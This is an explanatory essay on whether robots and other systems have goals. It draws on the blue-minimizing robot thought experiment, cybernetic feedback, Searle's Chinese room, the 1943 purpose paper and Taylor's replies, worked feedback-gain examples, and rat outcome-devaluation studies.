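# Do robots need goals of their own to act in the world?

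## What it means for a robot to have a goal

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. Engineers, owners and bystanders mostly describe robots by their goals. They say that a vacuum cleaner is trying to cover the whole floor, or that a warehouse robot is trying to bring a shelf to the packer. The question of whether such talk refers to anything in the machine predates most robots. Biologists and philosophers argued about purpose in animals through the middle decades of the twentieth century, and in the 1940s researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, extended the argument to mechanical devices. The question is hard partly because "goal" has several meanings, and a machine can have a goal in one sense but not in the others.

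### A robot that shoots at blue things

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, separates some of these things. His robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret, and its program contains only the following steps. The robot rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round, and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the matching part of the scene, and rolls on.

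Anyone watching would say the robot is trying to rid the world of blue things. Alexander suggests that the US Department of Homeland Security may have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. On a battlefield where the laser destroys whatever it hits, the description works well because an observer can use it to predict where the next shot will go.

Alexander then changes the robot's surroundings by having a grey projector cast a hologram of a blue object into a room. Burning the projector would remove the blue, but on every visit the robot passes over the projector and fires through the hologram. Next he alters the sensor with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to stop someone fitting the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, and afterwards it makes no correction and starts shooting at yellow things. In both cases, an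 observer could have predicted the robot's behaviour correctly from its program but not from its supposed goal.

One could revise the goal to fit the robot's behavior, for example by saying that the robot minimizes whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. The comparison is fair, because each revision is made after the failure it explains and predicts nothing further. After enough revisions, the goal only restates the robot's program in terms of what the robot wants. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", where utility is a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better.

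Running a program doesn't rule out having a goal. Every robot runs some program and every brain runs on cells, so if having a mechanism ruled out having a goal, nothing would have one. The case against this robot having a goal rests on its behavior in unusual surroundings. Its program and its supposed goal lead to the same predictions in ordinary surroundings, but in unusual ones the predictions differ, and those based on the goal are wrong.

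The thought experiment also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. Like the observer, the module concludes that the robot is a blue-minimizer. If it learns how hologram projectors work, it will understand that shooting at a hologram is useless. If the robot is fitted with the lens, the module will know that the robot is hitting the wrong things, and may be horrified. The laser will keep firing in both cases because the module has no connection to the trigger.

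The same mismatch occurs in biology. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the *Portia* spider, which hunts by making long detours round obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way. Experiments showed that the spider chooses the direction of each next step by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it appears to survey the ground and plan a route. A biologist who explained the detour by a plan would get the mechanism wrong, and would presumably also mispredict the spider's path where following the lines takes it the wrong way.

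According to Okasha, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that no firm line separates real aims from "as if" aims, and that the only question is whether describing a system by its aims is useful. On that view, describing Alexander's robot this way is useful on the battlefield but not in the projector room. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right about the line, but points out that there are still clear cases on either side, such as the spider and, it seems, the blue-minimizing robot.

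### Three questions about one word

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, complained in *Difference-Engines* that people who talk about a goal "mix a thousand meanings in one word". This section needs only five terms, starting with *goal-like behaviour*, which is behaviour that an observer can describe as aimed at an outcome, whatever produces it. Alexander's robot shows a lot of this behaviour, but that doesn't tell us whether anything inside the robot represents the outcome, whether a single goal governs the whole machine, or whether the outcome matters to the robot.

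A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action, so that changing the state changes what the system pursues. The blue threshold stands only for a camera reading that sets off a shot. An engineer could make the robot shoot at red things by editing the program to check for red, but the program would still have no represented goal, because nothing in it stands for the state of the world that the shot should bring about.

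In the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a variant of Alexander's robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and its utility function counts blue cells as bad. Outwardly it behaves exactly like Alexander's robot, and it too wastes shots on the hologram, each time falsely predicting success. But if somebody corrected its grid model to show that holograms survive a laser and vanish when their projector burns, the same utility function would favour shooting the projector. Alexander's robot can receive the same facts in its side module and carry on as before.

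So two machines can ordinarily behave in exactly the same way even if only one of them represents a goal internally. Okasha objects more generally to defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone, because a system's behaviour leaves open which goal, if any, it is pursuing. He thinks it is better to look at the system's inner workings. On his account, one way a system can produce goal-directed behaviour is to represent the goal internally, compare it with the actual state, and change the actual state to match.

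A robot can have a goal that differs from the one its builders intended. A commenter noted that the utility function in Dai's variant counts blue cells in the grid. If nothing requires the grid to match the world, the robot could do as well by tampering with the camera as by burning blue objects.

Other writers require more. Minsky, in *Intentions and Goals*, asks for a description of a possible future situation, some way of recognising how the present differs from it, and a set of methods for reducing the differences. Alexander's robot has only one method and no such description. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose definition *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes, requires a representation of the causal link between the action and its outcome, working together with a representation of the outcome's current value. Dai's robot nominally has both, but its prediction is fixed,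 so it would not meet Dickinson's further requirement that the system learn when the causal link changes. Okasha considers that requirement too strict for animals, and Dai's robot meets the looser standard.

A *unified goal* is one goal, or one consistent ranking of outcomes, that governs the whole system. A robot can represent goals without having a unified one. For example, a cart might have two controllers that take turns running its motors, one with the kitchen stored as its destination and the other with the garage. The cart represents two goals but has no ranking between them, and it may never reach either place.

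The reverse combination occurs in insects, at least if the goal is the "as if" goal of an evolutionary explanation. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and biologists explain this as if the bees wanted the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha says a bee has no such desire, because its nervous system is too simple and it obeys hormonal impulses. Yet its traits mostly serve one end, reproductive success, which nothing in the bee needs to represent. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and a parasite can disrupt it. When a liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which is what the parasite needs. The rest of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant's survival. Okasha argues that it makes sense to attribute goals to a whole organism only where such conflicts are rare. Whether they are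 rare in robots is an empirical question, and robots built from separate modules give some reason to doubt it.

An *internal value* is a state or signal, such as a need or a reward, that marks outcomes as better or worse for a system's own control. The utility function in Dai's robot is an example. A system can have internal value without representing a goal. A solar-powered robot might turn at random, more often when its charge is falling and less often when its charge is rising. It would tend to spend its time in bright places, though it has no map and no stored description of a bright place. It is also possible to represent a goal without having internal value. A delivery cart might store a room number, look up the route in a table, follow it and stop at the end. Changing the number changes where the cart goes, but no signal in the cart marks arrival as better than getting stuck on the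 way.

An *own goal* is a goal that belongs to the system itself, rather than one that its designer, user or observer assigns to it. Alexander assigns the goal of destroying blue things to the Department of Homeland Security, and says that it became a lost purpose once somebody turned it into code. The department may not have wanted to destroy blue things as such, since the colour was only a cue for the enemy. Okasha discusses a similar difference between what a behaviour responds to and what it is for. Plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light, but the benefit that explains this habit is probably something that goes along with light levels, such as escaping predators.

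Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, connect ownership with the possibility of failure. Intentional behaviour can go well or badly, and they ask how a system could act by its own norms. When Alexander's robot fires through a hologram, its program has run without a fault. An onlooker sees a failure because the shot fell short of the onlooker's standard, or the department's.

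### McFarland's classes of system

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, classified systems by how they reach an end state. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a blog post, summarises the scheme from his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. A goal-achieving system registers that the end state has arrived, perhaps only implicitly, as a doorbell buzzer does when somebody presses the button. A goal-seeking system moves towards an end state without recognising that it is doing so. The post's example is a marble that circles in a bowl and settles at the bottom; a mechanical example could be a door with a spring closer. A goal-directed system contains a representation of the end state, and its behaviour is directed at bringing that state about. The post puts human planning in this class, along with feedback control, in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives the correction.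 Its example of feedback control is a thermostat.

Alexander's robot fits best among the goal-seeking systems. Its result depends on its surroundings, just as the marble's resting place depends on how the bowl is tilted. When the lens is fitted, the robot clears away a different colour. Dai's version, by contrast, is goal-directed.

The scheme is useful mainly because it separates reaching an end from representing one, but its boundaries are open to dispute. Many philosophers would deny that the marble has a goal of any kind. *Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* (1992) treats a pendulum returning to rest as a clear example of a system without a goal, unlike a woodpecker hunting for grubs. At the other end, the scheme puts thermostats and human planners in the same very wide class. A thermostat has a target setting but lacks the stock of different methods that Minsky requires, and it is debatable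 whether its setting counts as a representation.

In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues (1989) debated whether anyone needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour. McFarland doubted that scientists need it to study animals, while the philosopher Alan Montefiore held that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without it. According to Okasha, McFarland even called people's belief in their own goal-directedness a delusion produced by natural selection, apparently because he didn't believe in mental representations at all. That is hard to reconcile with a scheme that lists human planning as goal-directed. Either McFarland had softened his view by the time of the later book, or the blog post oversimplifies.

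### Two meanings of "simulate"

People often say that a robot only simulates having a goal. The verb has two meanings, and they lead to different conclusions.

To simulate can mean to imitate outward behaviour. Alexander's robot simulates a hater of blue in this sense, and so would a puppet. The imitation is good if an onlooker can't tell it from the real thing, regardless of what is happening inside the imitator.

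To simulate can also mean to run a model, which is a set of internal states that represent the parts of another system and change as those parts would. Dai's robot runs a crude model when it predicts what a cell will look like after a shot. A model can be wrong about the world even when the behaviour looks right, as the hologram shows.

The difference between representing a goal and being guided by it is clearest when a robot models another agent. Suppose a household robot predicts where its owner will walk next by modelling her as someone who wants tea. The robot then represents a goal, but the goal is hers, and the robot may use the prediction only to keep out of her way. If engineers connect the same model to the motors, so that the robot does whatever a person wanting tea would do, the represented outcome now steers the robot's actions. By the definition above, it is then a represented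 goal of the robot and can't be discounted as "only simulated", though this leaves open whether it is the robot's own goal.

### Goals and consciousness

Having a goal is different from being conscious. The definitions above concern the role a state plays in controlling behaviour, while being conscious, in the sense relevant here, means having experiences. Someone lying in the sun with nothing in mind to do is conscious without pursuing anything, and cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of the brain whose workings nobody experiences. Okasha says that an agent can represent a goal without doing so consciously, and that conscious representation is a special case.

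Some authors tie having a goal to being conscious. On what the philosopher Ernest Nagel called the intentional view, the model case of goal-directedness is an intelligent agent consciously pursuing an outcome it has in mind, and other systems are goal-directed only to the extent that they resemble that case. Andrew Woodfield defended a version in which the core idea is wanting, and a broader idea covers any inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that this view makes no sense of goals in parts of organisms, in organisms too simple to have beliefs, or in machines. Okasha raises the possibility that the processes people call goal-directed have little in common except that they remind people of conscious aiming. That would explain why people readily associate goals with consciousness, without implying that having a goal requires it.

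Even if Alexander's side module had every experience a person could have, including shame at what the laser is doing, the robot would still have no represented goal of removing blue, because none of that experience affects the laser.

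## What a body adds to a computer, and whether feedback is a goal

An ordinary computer program, such as one that sorts a list of names, is as cut off from action as the side module in Alexander's robot. It reads the list and prints a result, but printing the result doesn't affect its next input.

### Where a robot differs from a calculation

A robot's outputs change its next inputs. When a wheeled robot turns left, its camera gets a new view, and the program has to choose the next movement from that view. A bad turn affects every later input, but the program can use those inputs to correct its course.

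Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, built a research programme on this loop. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators (devices, such as motors, that turn signals into movement) and that typed input and output are no substitute. He thought a robot has little need of a detailed internal description of its surroundings, because they are always up to date and it can sense them again. His robot Allen had to keep sensing constantly. One part of its program chose a heading towards a distant place, but another part steered around obstacles, so the robot didn't always follow that heading. The first part had to track the robot's actual movement from its wheels and send corrections to the second.

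A robot must also act in physical time. A slow sorting program still produces the right list, but a moving robot that reacts too slowly to a staircase falls down it. Brooks's group met a mild form of this problem with Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with simple infrared sensors. The cars moved so fast relative to their sensing range that the group had to program them to brake actively. Cutting the motors alone would presumably have let them roll into obstacles.

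A robot's errors can also do physical damage. If a program sorts a list badly, a user can delete the list and run the program again, but rerunning a robot's program won't mend a glass that the robot gripped too hard. Some errors limit what the robot can do next, as when it drives too far from its charger and the battery runs flat.

None of this requires a body in the everyday sense. A software agent is a program that sends commands to other computers over a network and uses the replies to choose its next command. If an agent running an online shop lowers a price, orders rise, and those orders become part of its next input. If its bid in an auction for stock arrives a second late, the bid is worthless. If it deletes the only copy of the customer records, they are gone for good, like the broken glass. And if it tells a warehouse to ship the wrong goods, lorries will carry them across the country.

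So a software agent, unlike a sorting program, resembles a robot in that its outputs affect its later inputs. A chess program is somewhere in between, since its moves change the position it faces next, but the position usually stays the same while the program computes, and losing a game damages nothing. The remaining differences between robots and software agents are a matter of degree. If an agent's program stalls while writing an email, the draft stays as it is, but a walking robot whose program stalls mid-step may fall over. Friction, momentum and wear also make the effects of motor commands less predictable than those of most typed commands. For the question about goals, though, the loop from output back to input matters more than the physical body, because feedback requires that loop.

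### A simulated storm and a simulated controller

Someone might accept all this and still say that the computer inside a robot only simulates control. The best-known support comes from the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

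The simulated storm shows that a simulation can lack some property of the thing it simulates, but not which properties it will lack. The blogger davidpreichert makes this point in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, against people who treat the example as a refutation on its own. The Conscious Entities blog post *Dancing Pixies* (2009) adds that rain is a loaded choice, because rain has to be made of water. Addition doesn't depend on its material in that way, so a program that simulates a mechanical adding machine really does add.

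A simulation of a controller can really control something, just as a simulation of addition really adds. Suppose an engineer replaces the electronic unit that steers a model boat with a laptop that simulates the unit, and connects the laptop to the rudder motor. The boat steers as before, because the unit only ever sent signals to the motor, and the laptop now sends the same signals. A simulated storm connected to garden sprinklers is different, because the sprinklers would have to supply the water that the simulation lacks.

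The laptop does have to be fast enough. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans tied together with string and about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a moving body through the real world. The power to control something therefore belongs to a running machine, not to a program on paper. Searle would agree, because he thinks a program's only causal power is to produce its next step when a machine runs it, and any further powers belong to the particular machine. But he infers that programming can't be what gives a machine a mind, while Dennett thinks the right programming, at the right speed, is what could give it one.

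In his main argument, Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's, but the person in the room understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. In what he calls the robot reply, some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that the program would perceive and handle things as well as exchange symbols with people. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding.

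To answer them, Searle imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rulebook as before. He says that the robot has no *intentional* states, meaning states that are about or directed at something, as beliefs and desires are, and that it moves about because of its wiring and program.

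Searle doesn't deny that the arms in this story move, or that they will pick up cups if the rulebook is good enough. He even grants that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved enough like a human being and they knew nothing about its insides. His objection to the robot reply is entirely about meaning.

On meaning, Searle's answer is weaker than it looks. The man is only a part of the robot, and a part can be ignorant of something that the whole is sensitive to. Searle had dealt with a similar objection to the original room by having the man memorise the whole rulebook and work outdoors, so that nothing of the system remained outside him. That move doesn't work so easily for the robot, because the man can't memorise the camera, the arm and the cup. If a symbol stands for a cup partly because cups cause it to appear and partly because it guides the arm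 to cups, then memorising the rules leaves out the connections that give the symbol its meaning. Searle repeats the thought experiment without refuting this account of meaning, though the robot reply, as he reports it, includes no argument for the account either. He is right that anyone who adds a camera and arms has conceded that shuffling symbols is not enough.

A state in a computer can steer real motors, which a represented goal must do. It remains open whether the state also stands for an outcome in a sense that would satisfy Searle. Whether a robot could be conscious is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness, and that someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness could accept that a robot might be conscious without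 understanding any language.

### How the 1943 paper classified behaviour

Nearly forty years earlier, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to define purpose without asking what anything means to the machine. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they proposed to study an object only by what goes into it and what comes out, leaving its internal structure aside. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then narrowed this very wide class by a series of divisions.

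"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by where its energy comes from. In passive behaviour the energy comes from outside the object, as when somebody throws a stone. A soaring bird also counts as passive, because it only directs energy that stays in the air around it. In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy, perhaps from a store, so a robot running on its battery is active.

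"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, as when a torpedo touches a ship.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Feedback here means negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal at each moment controls what it does, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the original signal without correcting it. The paper's example of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a snake striking at a frog, because the strike is probably too fast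 for the snake to adjust it by sight.

Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it responds to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which the three authors call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. Sensors limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, the authors say, because it can learn from smell only how near the source is. The classification applies to both animals and machines, and the authors said that no difference in kind between the two had appeared so far.

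They rejected the idea that every machine is purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, and clocks run in an orderly way, but a clock's hands don't move toward any particular final position. A person can use a gun to hit a target, but can just as easily fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differs because signals from the target alter its course. They called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

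That phrase doesn't fit well with "may be interpreted". If a thing is purposeful because someone can interpret it as directed to a goal, then its purpose depends on the interpreter, and a fanciful observer could say the clock is trying to reach midnight. If the torpedo is intrinsically purposeful, the observer shouldn't matter. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw that their wording was vague and defended it by pointing to voluntary action. They argued that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose and not the separate muscle contractions, so the purpose is a physiological fact, not an interpretation. That may be true of people, but the defence doesn't apply to a torpedo, which makes no voluntary decisions.

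Feedback is a more objective criterion. An observer can tow the target ship sideways and see whether the torpedo turns to follow it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. But the observer has already picked out the ship as the goal. When the paper restates its definition of feedback behaviour, it describes the error as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so a definition that was meant to be exact still depends on interpretation.

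"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't count a gun's behaviour as purposeful, but its examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback include a machine that someone sets to run into a luminous object although it can't detect light. It is hard to see how this machine differs from an aimed gun. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. A snake striking at a frog, another of the paper's examples, presumably gets these signals when it sees the frog, but in the machine's case the person aiming it gets them.

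### Correcting an error step by step

The mechanism itself is simple enough to work through with numbers. Let a robot carry a light sensor, and let *e* be its heading error, the angle in degrees between the direction it faces and the direction of a lamp. At each step the robot turns towards the lamp through a fraction *k* of the error. What remains is

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

so each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, and after *t* steps the original error has shrunk or grown by the factor (1 − k)^t. Starting from 40 degrees, different values of *k* give the following errors, where a minus sign means that the lamp is now on the other side.

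| *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| 2.5 | 40 | −60 | 90 | −135 |

The error shrinks towards zero only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. At 2.5 the robot still turns towards the lamp every time, but it overshoots by more than its previous error, so its next turn is even larger. The 1943 paper describes this failure in a light-seeking machine and compares it to a tremor in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. A patient's hand is steady at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

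Delay can have the same effect as too large a *k*. With *k* = 1 and no delay, the robot faces the lamp after a single turn. If its computer is slow, so that each turn uses the error from one step earlier, and the error starts out steady at 40 degrees, the errors run 40, 0, −40, −40, 0, 40, 40 and so on. The robot swings from side to side forever, although the rule and the value of *k* haven't changed. Dennett's two machines differ in the same way, but here the delay makes the robot fail at its task instead of just finishing late.

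Prediction helps a robot track a moving lamp. If the lamp shifts 5 degrees further away at every step, a robot with *k* = 0.5 never catches up. Its error settles at 10 degrees, where each turn of 5 degrees cancels the lamp's movement. In general, the error settles at the lamp's movement per step divided by *k*. A robot that estimates the lamp's speed and adds those 5 degrees to each turn can reduce the error to zero, as the cat does by running toward where the mouse will be.

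These sums don't require the future to act on the present. This mattered in 1943, because many scientists distrusted *teleology*, the explanation of things by their ends. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to a 1728 treatise by the philosopher Christian Wolff. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited because people took it to mean a cause that comes later than its effect. In the robot, the error at each moment causes the turn, and the robot faces the lamp only afterwards.

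But equating feedback with having a goal is incomplete. The robots in the first and last rows of the table have the same sensor, motor and comparison, and differ only in one number. One comes to rest facing the lamp and the other spins about with growing swings. If only the first has the goal of facing the lamp, then a machine must succeed in order to have a goal. If both have it, an observer who relies on outward behaviour, as the 1943 paper recommends, will have trouble finding it in the second. According to *The Things We Do*, which uses a car's cruise control as its example, this early work left unclear how such a system represents its purpose and where the purpose comes from. In a cruise control, at least, the answers are easy to find, since the driver sets the speed and the system stores it.

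### The exchange with Taylor

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science contained the philosopher Richard Taylor's criticism of the paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Some of the objections in Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) concern the definitions. He observed that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. A rock beside a busy road would be behaving. He also noted that the paper he was criticising never defines "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on it. In the ordinary sense of the word, any two things in some mutual relationship are correlated, including the hands of a clock.

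Taylor also restated the idea of negative feedback and dropped the word "goal". He wrote that an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. If that is all there is to feedback, the goal is something the describer adds.

A cup of coffee shows how much the person describing a system can add. Suppose the coffee is 40 degrees warmer than the room and loses half of the difference every ten minutes. The difference is then 40, 20, 10 and 5 degrees, as in the first row of the table, and the coffee follows the same equation as the robot. It supplies its own energy, the heat it gives off. If somebody opens a window and the room cools, the coffee cools further to match, but hardly anyone would say that it aims at room temperature. The 1943 definition could exclude it because equal temperature isn't a correlation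 in time or space, but that seems a weak reason.

The better reason for distinguishing the robot from the coffee is its internal structure. In the robot, a sensor registers the angle, and a separate motor uses battery power to respond. An engineer could cut the wire between them or change the value of *k*. In the coffee, no part registers the temperature difference, because the difference itself drives the heat out. This distinguishes feedback control from settling, as when the marble comes to rest in its bowl, but it requires looking at internal structure, which the 1943 paper set out to avoid.

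Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They also complained that he hadn't offered his own conception of purpose, which they said weakened his criticisms. In his rejoinder Taylor accepted that he should have offered one but denied that the omission weakened his case. He was surely right to deny it, because a definition that includes things it shouldn't is defective even if nobody has a better one. He said their reply had cleared up some difficulties but that fundamental questions remained.

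One of Taylor's questions was how anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without bringing in human purposes. Every process ends somewhere, and an observer can call that end point its goal. Taylor also pointed out that the view wasn't new. More than thirty years earlier, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined a nearly identical thesis, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined an action as purposeful when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation, which requires more than a tendency to reach some state. Another early writer whom Taylor cited had described many self-correcting systems as cases of "auto-adjustment", without using the notion of purpose.

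Taylor's new conception brings in belief and desire, either of which may be tacit. He says that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. The proposal rules out the coffee and, most people would say, the torpedo. But since Taylor allows beliefs and desires that nobody is aware of, he can't identify them by what the agent experiences, and he still needs an account of which inner states of a machine would qualify as beliefs or desires. People disagree even about thermostats. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies that the study of the mind starts from the fact that thermostats don't have beliefs, and admits that he asserts this without argument.

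### Missing targets and several targets

The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object, and feedback as signals from the goal. If somebody launches the target-seeking torpedo into an empty sea, there is no ship for it to relate to or receive signals from, so by this definition it has no goal. Yet it is the same machine as one launched at a ship, and its engineers would say that it is searching for a target. Taylor's account allows for a missing target, since a person can want to find a ship that isn't there.

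A torpedo would turn towards a ship if there were one, but this isn't an adequate test of whether it has a goal. The test works for a torpedo in an empty sea, but not for one whose rudder has jammed, since that one wouldn't turn even with a ship in front of it. Most people would say that the jammed torpedo is failing to reach its target, and it can't fail to reach a target it doesn't have. The marble in its bowl would also pass the test, because it would roll back to the bottom if somebody pushed it.

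Several equally good targets cause a different problem. Suppose two equally bright lamps stand in front of the light-following robot, one 40 degrees to the left and one 40 degrees to the right. If its sensor reports the average direction of the light, the robot measures no error and drives straight between the lamps, reaching neither. Another robot might head for whichever lamp looks brighter at first, so a flicker in the sensor could send it left. It would be odd to say that the left-hand lamp had been its goal all along, but if its goal was only "a lamp", the goal is no longer a relation to any particular object.

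Even a single target allows several descriptions of the goal. When the torpedo strikes, it touches the hull, reaches the source of the engine noise, and reduces its steering error to zero. A decoy that makes the same noise can separate some of these outcomes. If the torpedo turns towards the decoy, as Alexander's robot fired at the hologram, it wasn't following the ship as such. But it would be reducing its steering error whichever decoy it followed, so one could argue that the goal was a sensor reading from the start.

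Some researchers hold a similar view about animals. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. On this view, a torpedo can have a goal even in an empty sea, because it can contain a setting for a reading that it isn't getting. But the view also implies that a torpedo that hits a decoy, or a robot that faces a mirror reflecting the lamp, has fully achieved its goal, and has failed only by the standards of the people who wanted a ship sunk or a lamp found.

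Where the target is located in the machine also matters. In the light-following robot described so far, the target is implicit in the wiring. The motor turns the robot until the lamp is straight ahead, but the robot contains no record of that target. Suppose an engineer adds a memory cell holding a number *h*, which is subtracted from the measured angle before the robot computes its turn. With *h* at 0, the robot behaves as before. With *h* at 30, where positive angles lie to the left, it settles with the lamp 30 degrees to its left, using the same sensor, motor and *k*.

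## How to test whether a goal is represented inside a system

The engineer who added a memory cell to the light-following robot knows which cell holds the target angle and can read it directly. Nobody has a wiring diagram like that for a rat or for a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. Researchers who want to know whether such a system represents a goal must either infer the goal from behaviour or search for it inside. Some goal will always fit everything the system does, so finding one that fits does not show that the system represents it.

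### Any behaviour is optimal for something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point with utility functions, and *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* summarises his argument. Record everything a system did, call the record h*, and define a utility function over possible histories:

U(h) = 1 if h is exactly h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

The system's actual history scores 1, the highest possible score, so its behaviour was optimal under this function. A rock that lay in a field for a century also maximised a function of this kind, and so did Alexander's robot when it fired through the hologram.

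Shah was criticising the common argument that a very capable AI system must have consistent preferences, because people could otherwise exploit it, and must therefore act as an expected utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that consistency rules out no behaviour, and so can't by itself imply that a system pursues goals.

The made-to-measure function also predicts nothing. If the robot had turned left instead of right, someone could have written an equally good function for that history. Watching the robot in more places doesn't solve this, because one can always define a function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot's program would do in each situation. This function fits even in the projector room, but only because it contains a copy of the program. Alexander's process of revising the goal after each failure would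 end with this function.

A goal that fits a system's behaviour is evidence only if there are limits on what counts as a goal. Shah wanted "human well-being" to count, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admitted that he had no theory to separate them. A commenter on his argument proposed counting something as a goal only if maximising utility is the simplest explanation of the behaviour. That excludes a utility function constructed to match the behaviour, because it is about as complicated as a description of the mechanism. Another limit is to require that a goal rank only outcomes in the world, not the system's own actions.

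Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the simplicity idea into a calculation. According to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, they compared two kinds of explanation for movements in toy environments, one treating the mover as a mechanical device and the other as an agent with a goal. Their method classified running in circles as device-like and heading straight for one zone as agent-like, as most people would. But Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that the method reveals little when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the behaviour is already as short to describe as it can be. They also give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A record of what the rock does can't show that it stops the water only by accident. To find that out, one has to widen the pipe and see whether the rock adjusts.

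### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have used such interventions on animals for decades. They distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible but takes effort, from habit, which is automatic and takes little effort but is inflexible. Either could explain why a hungry rat presses a lever for food.

The standard test is outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, away from the lever, for instance by making the animal ill after it eats the food. When the animal gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers food. If the animal presses less than one whose food is still attractive, its pressing depends on the value of the outcome. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

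The lever has to deliver nothing in the final stage because a rat that received the spoiled food could learn then that pressing leads to something nasty. With no food delivered, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

C. D. Adams (1982) ran a classic version of this test in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*. He trained some rats to press a lever for sugar pellets until they had made 100 rewarded presses, and others until they had made 500. He then gave rats from both groups an aversion to the pellets by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats had the injections at other times. When he tested the rats without pellets, those with the aversion in the 100-press group pressed less than their controls.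 Those in the 500-press group pressed about as much as their controls, even though they were now averse to the pellets. Watching the training sessions would not have revealed this difference, because both groups were pressing the lever and getting sugar.

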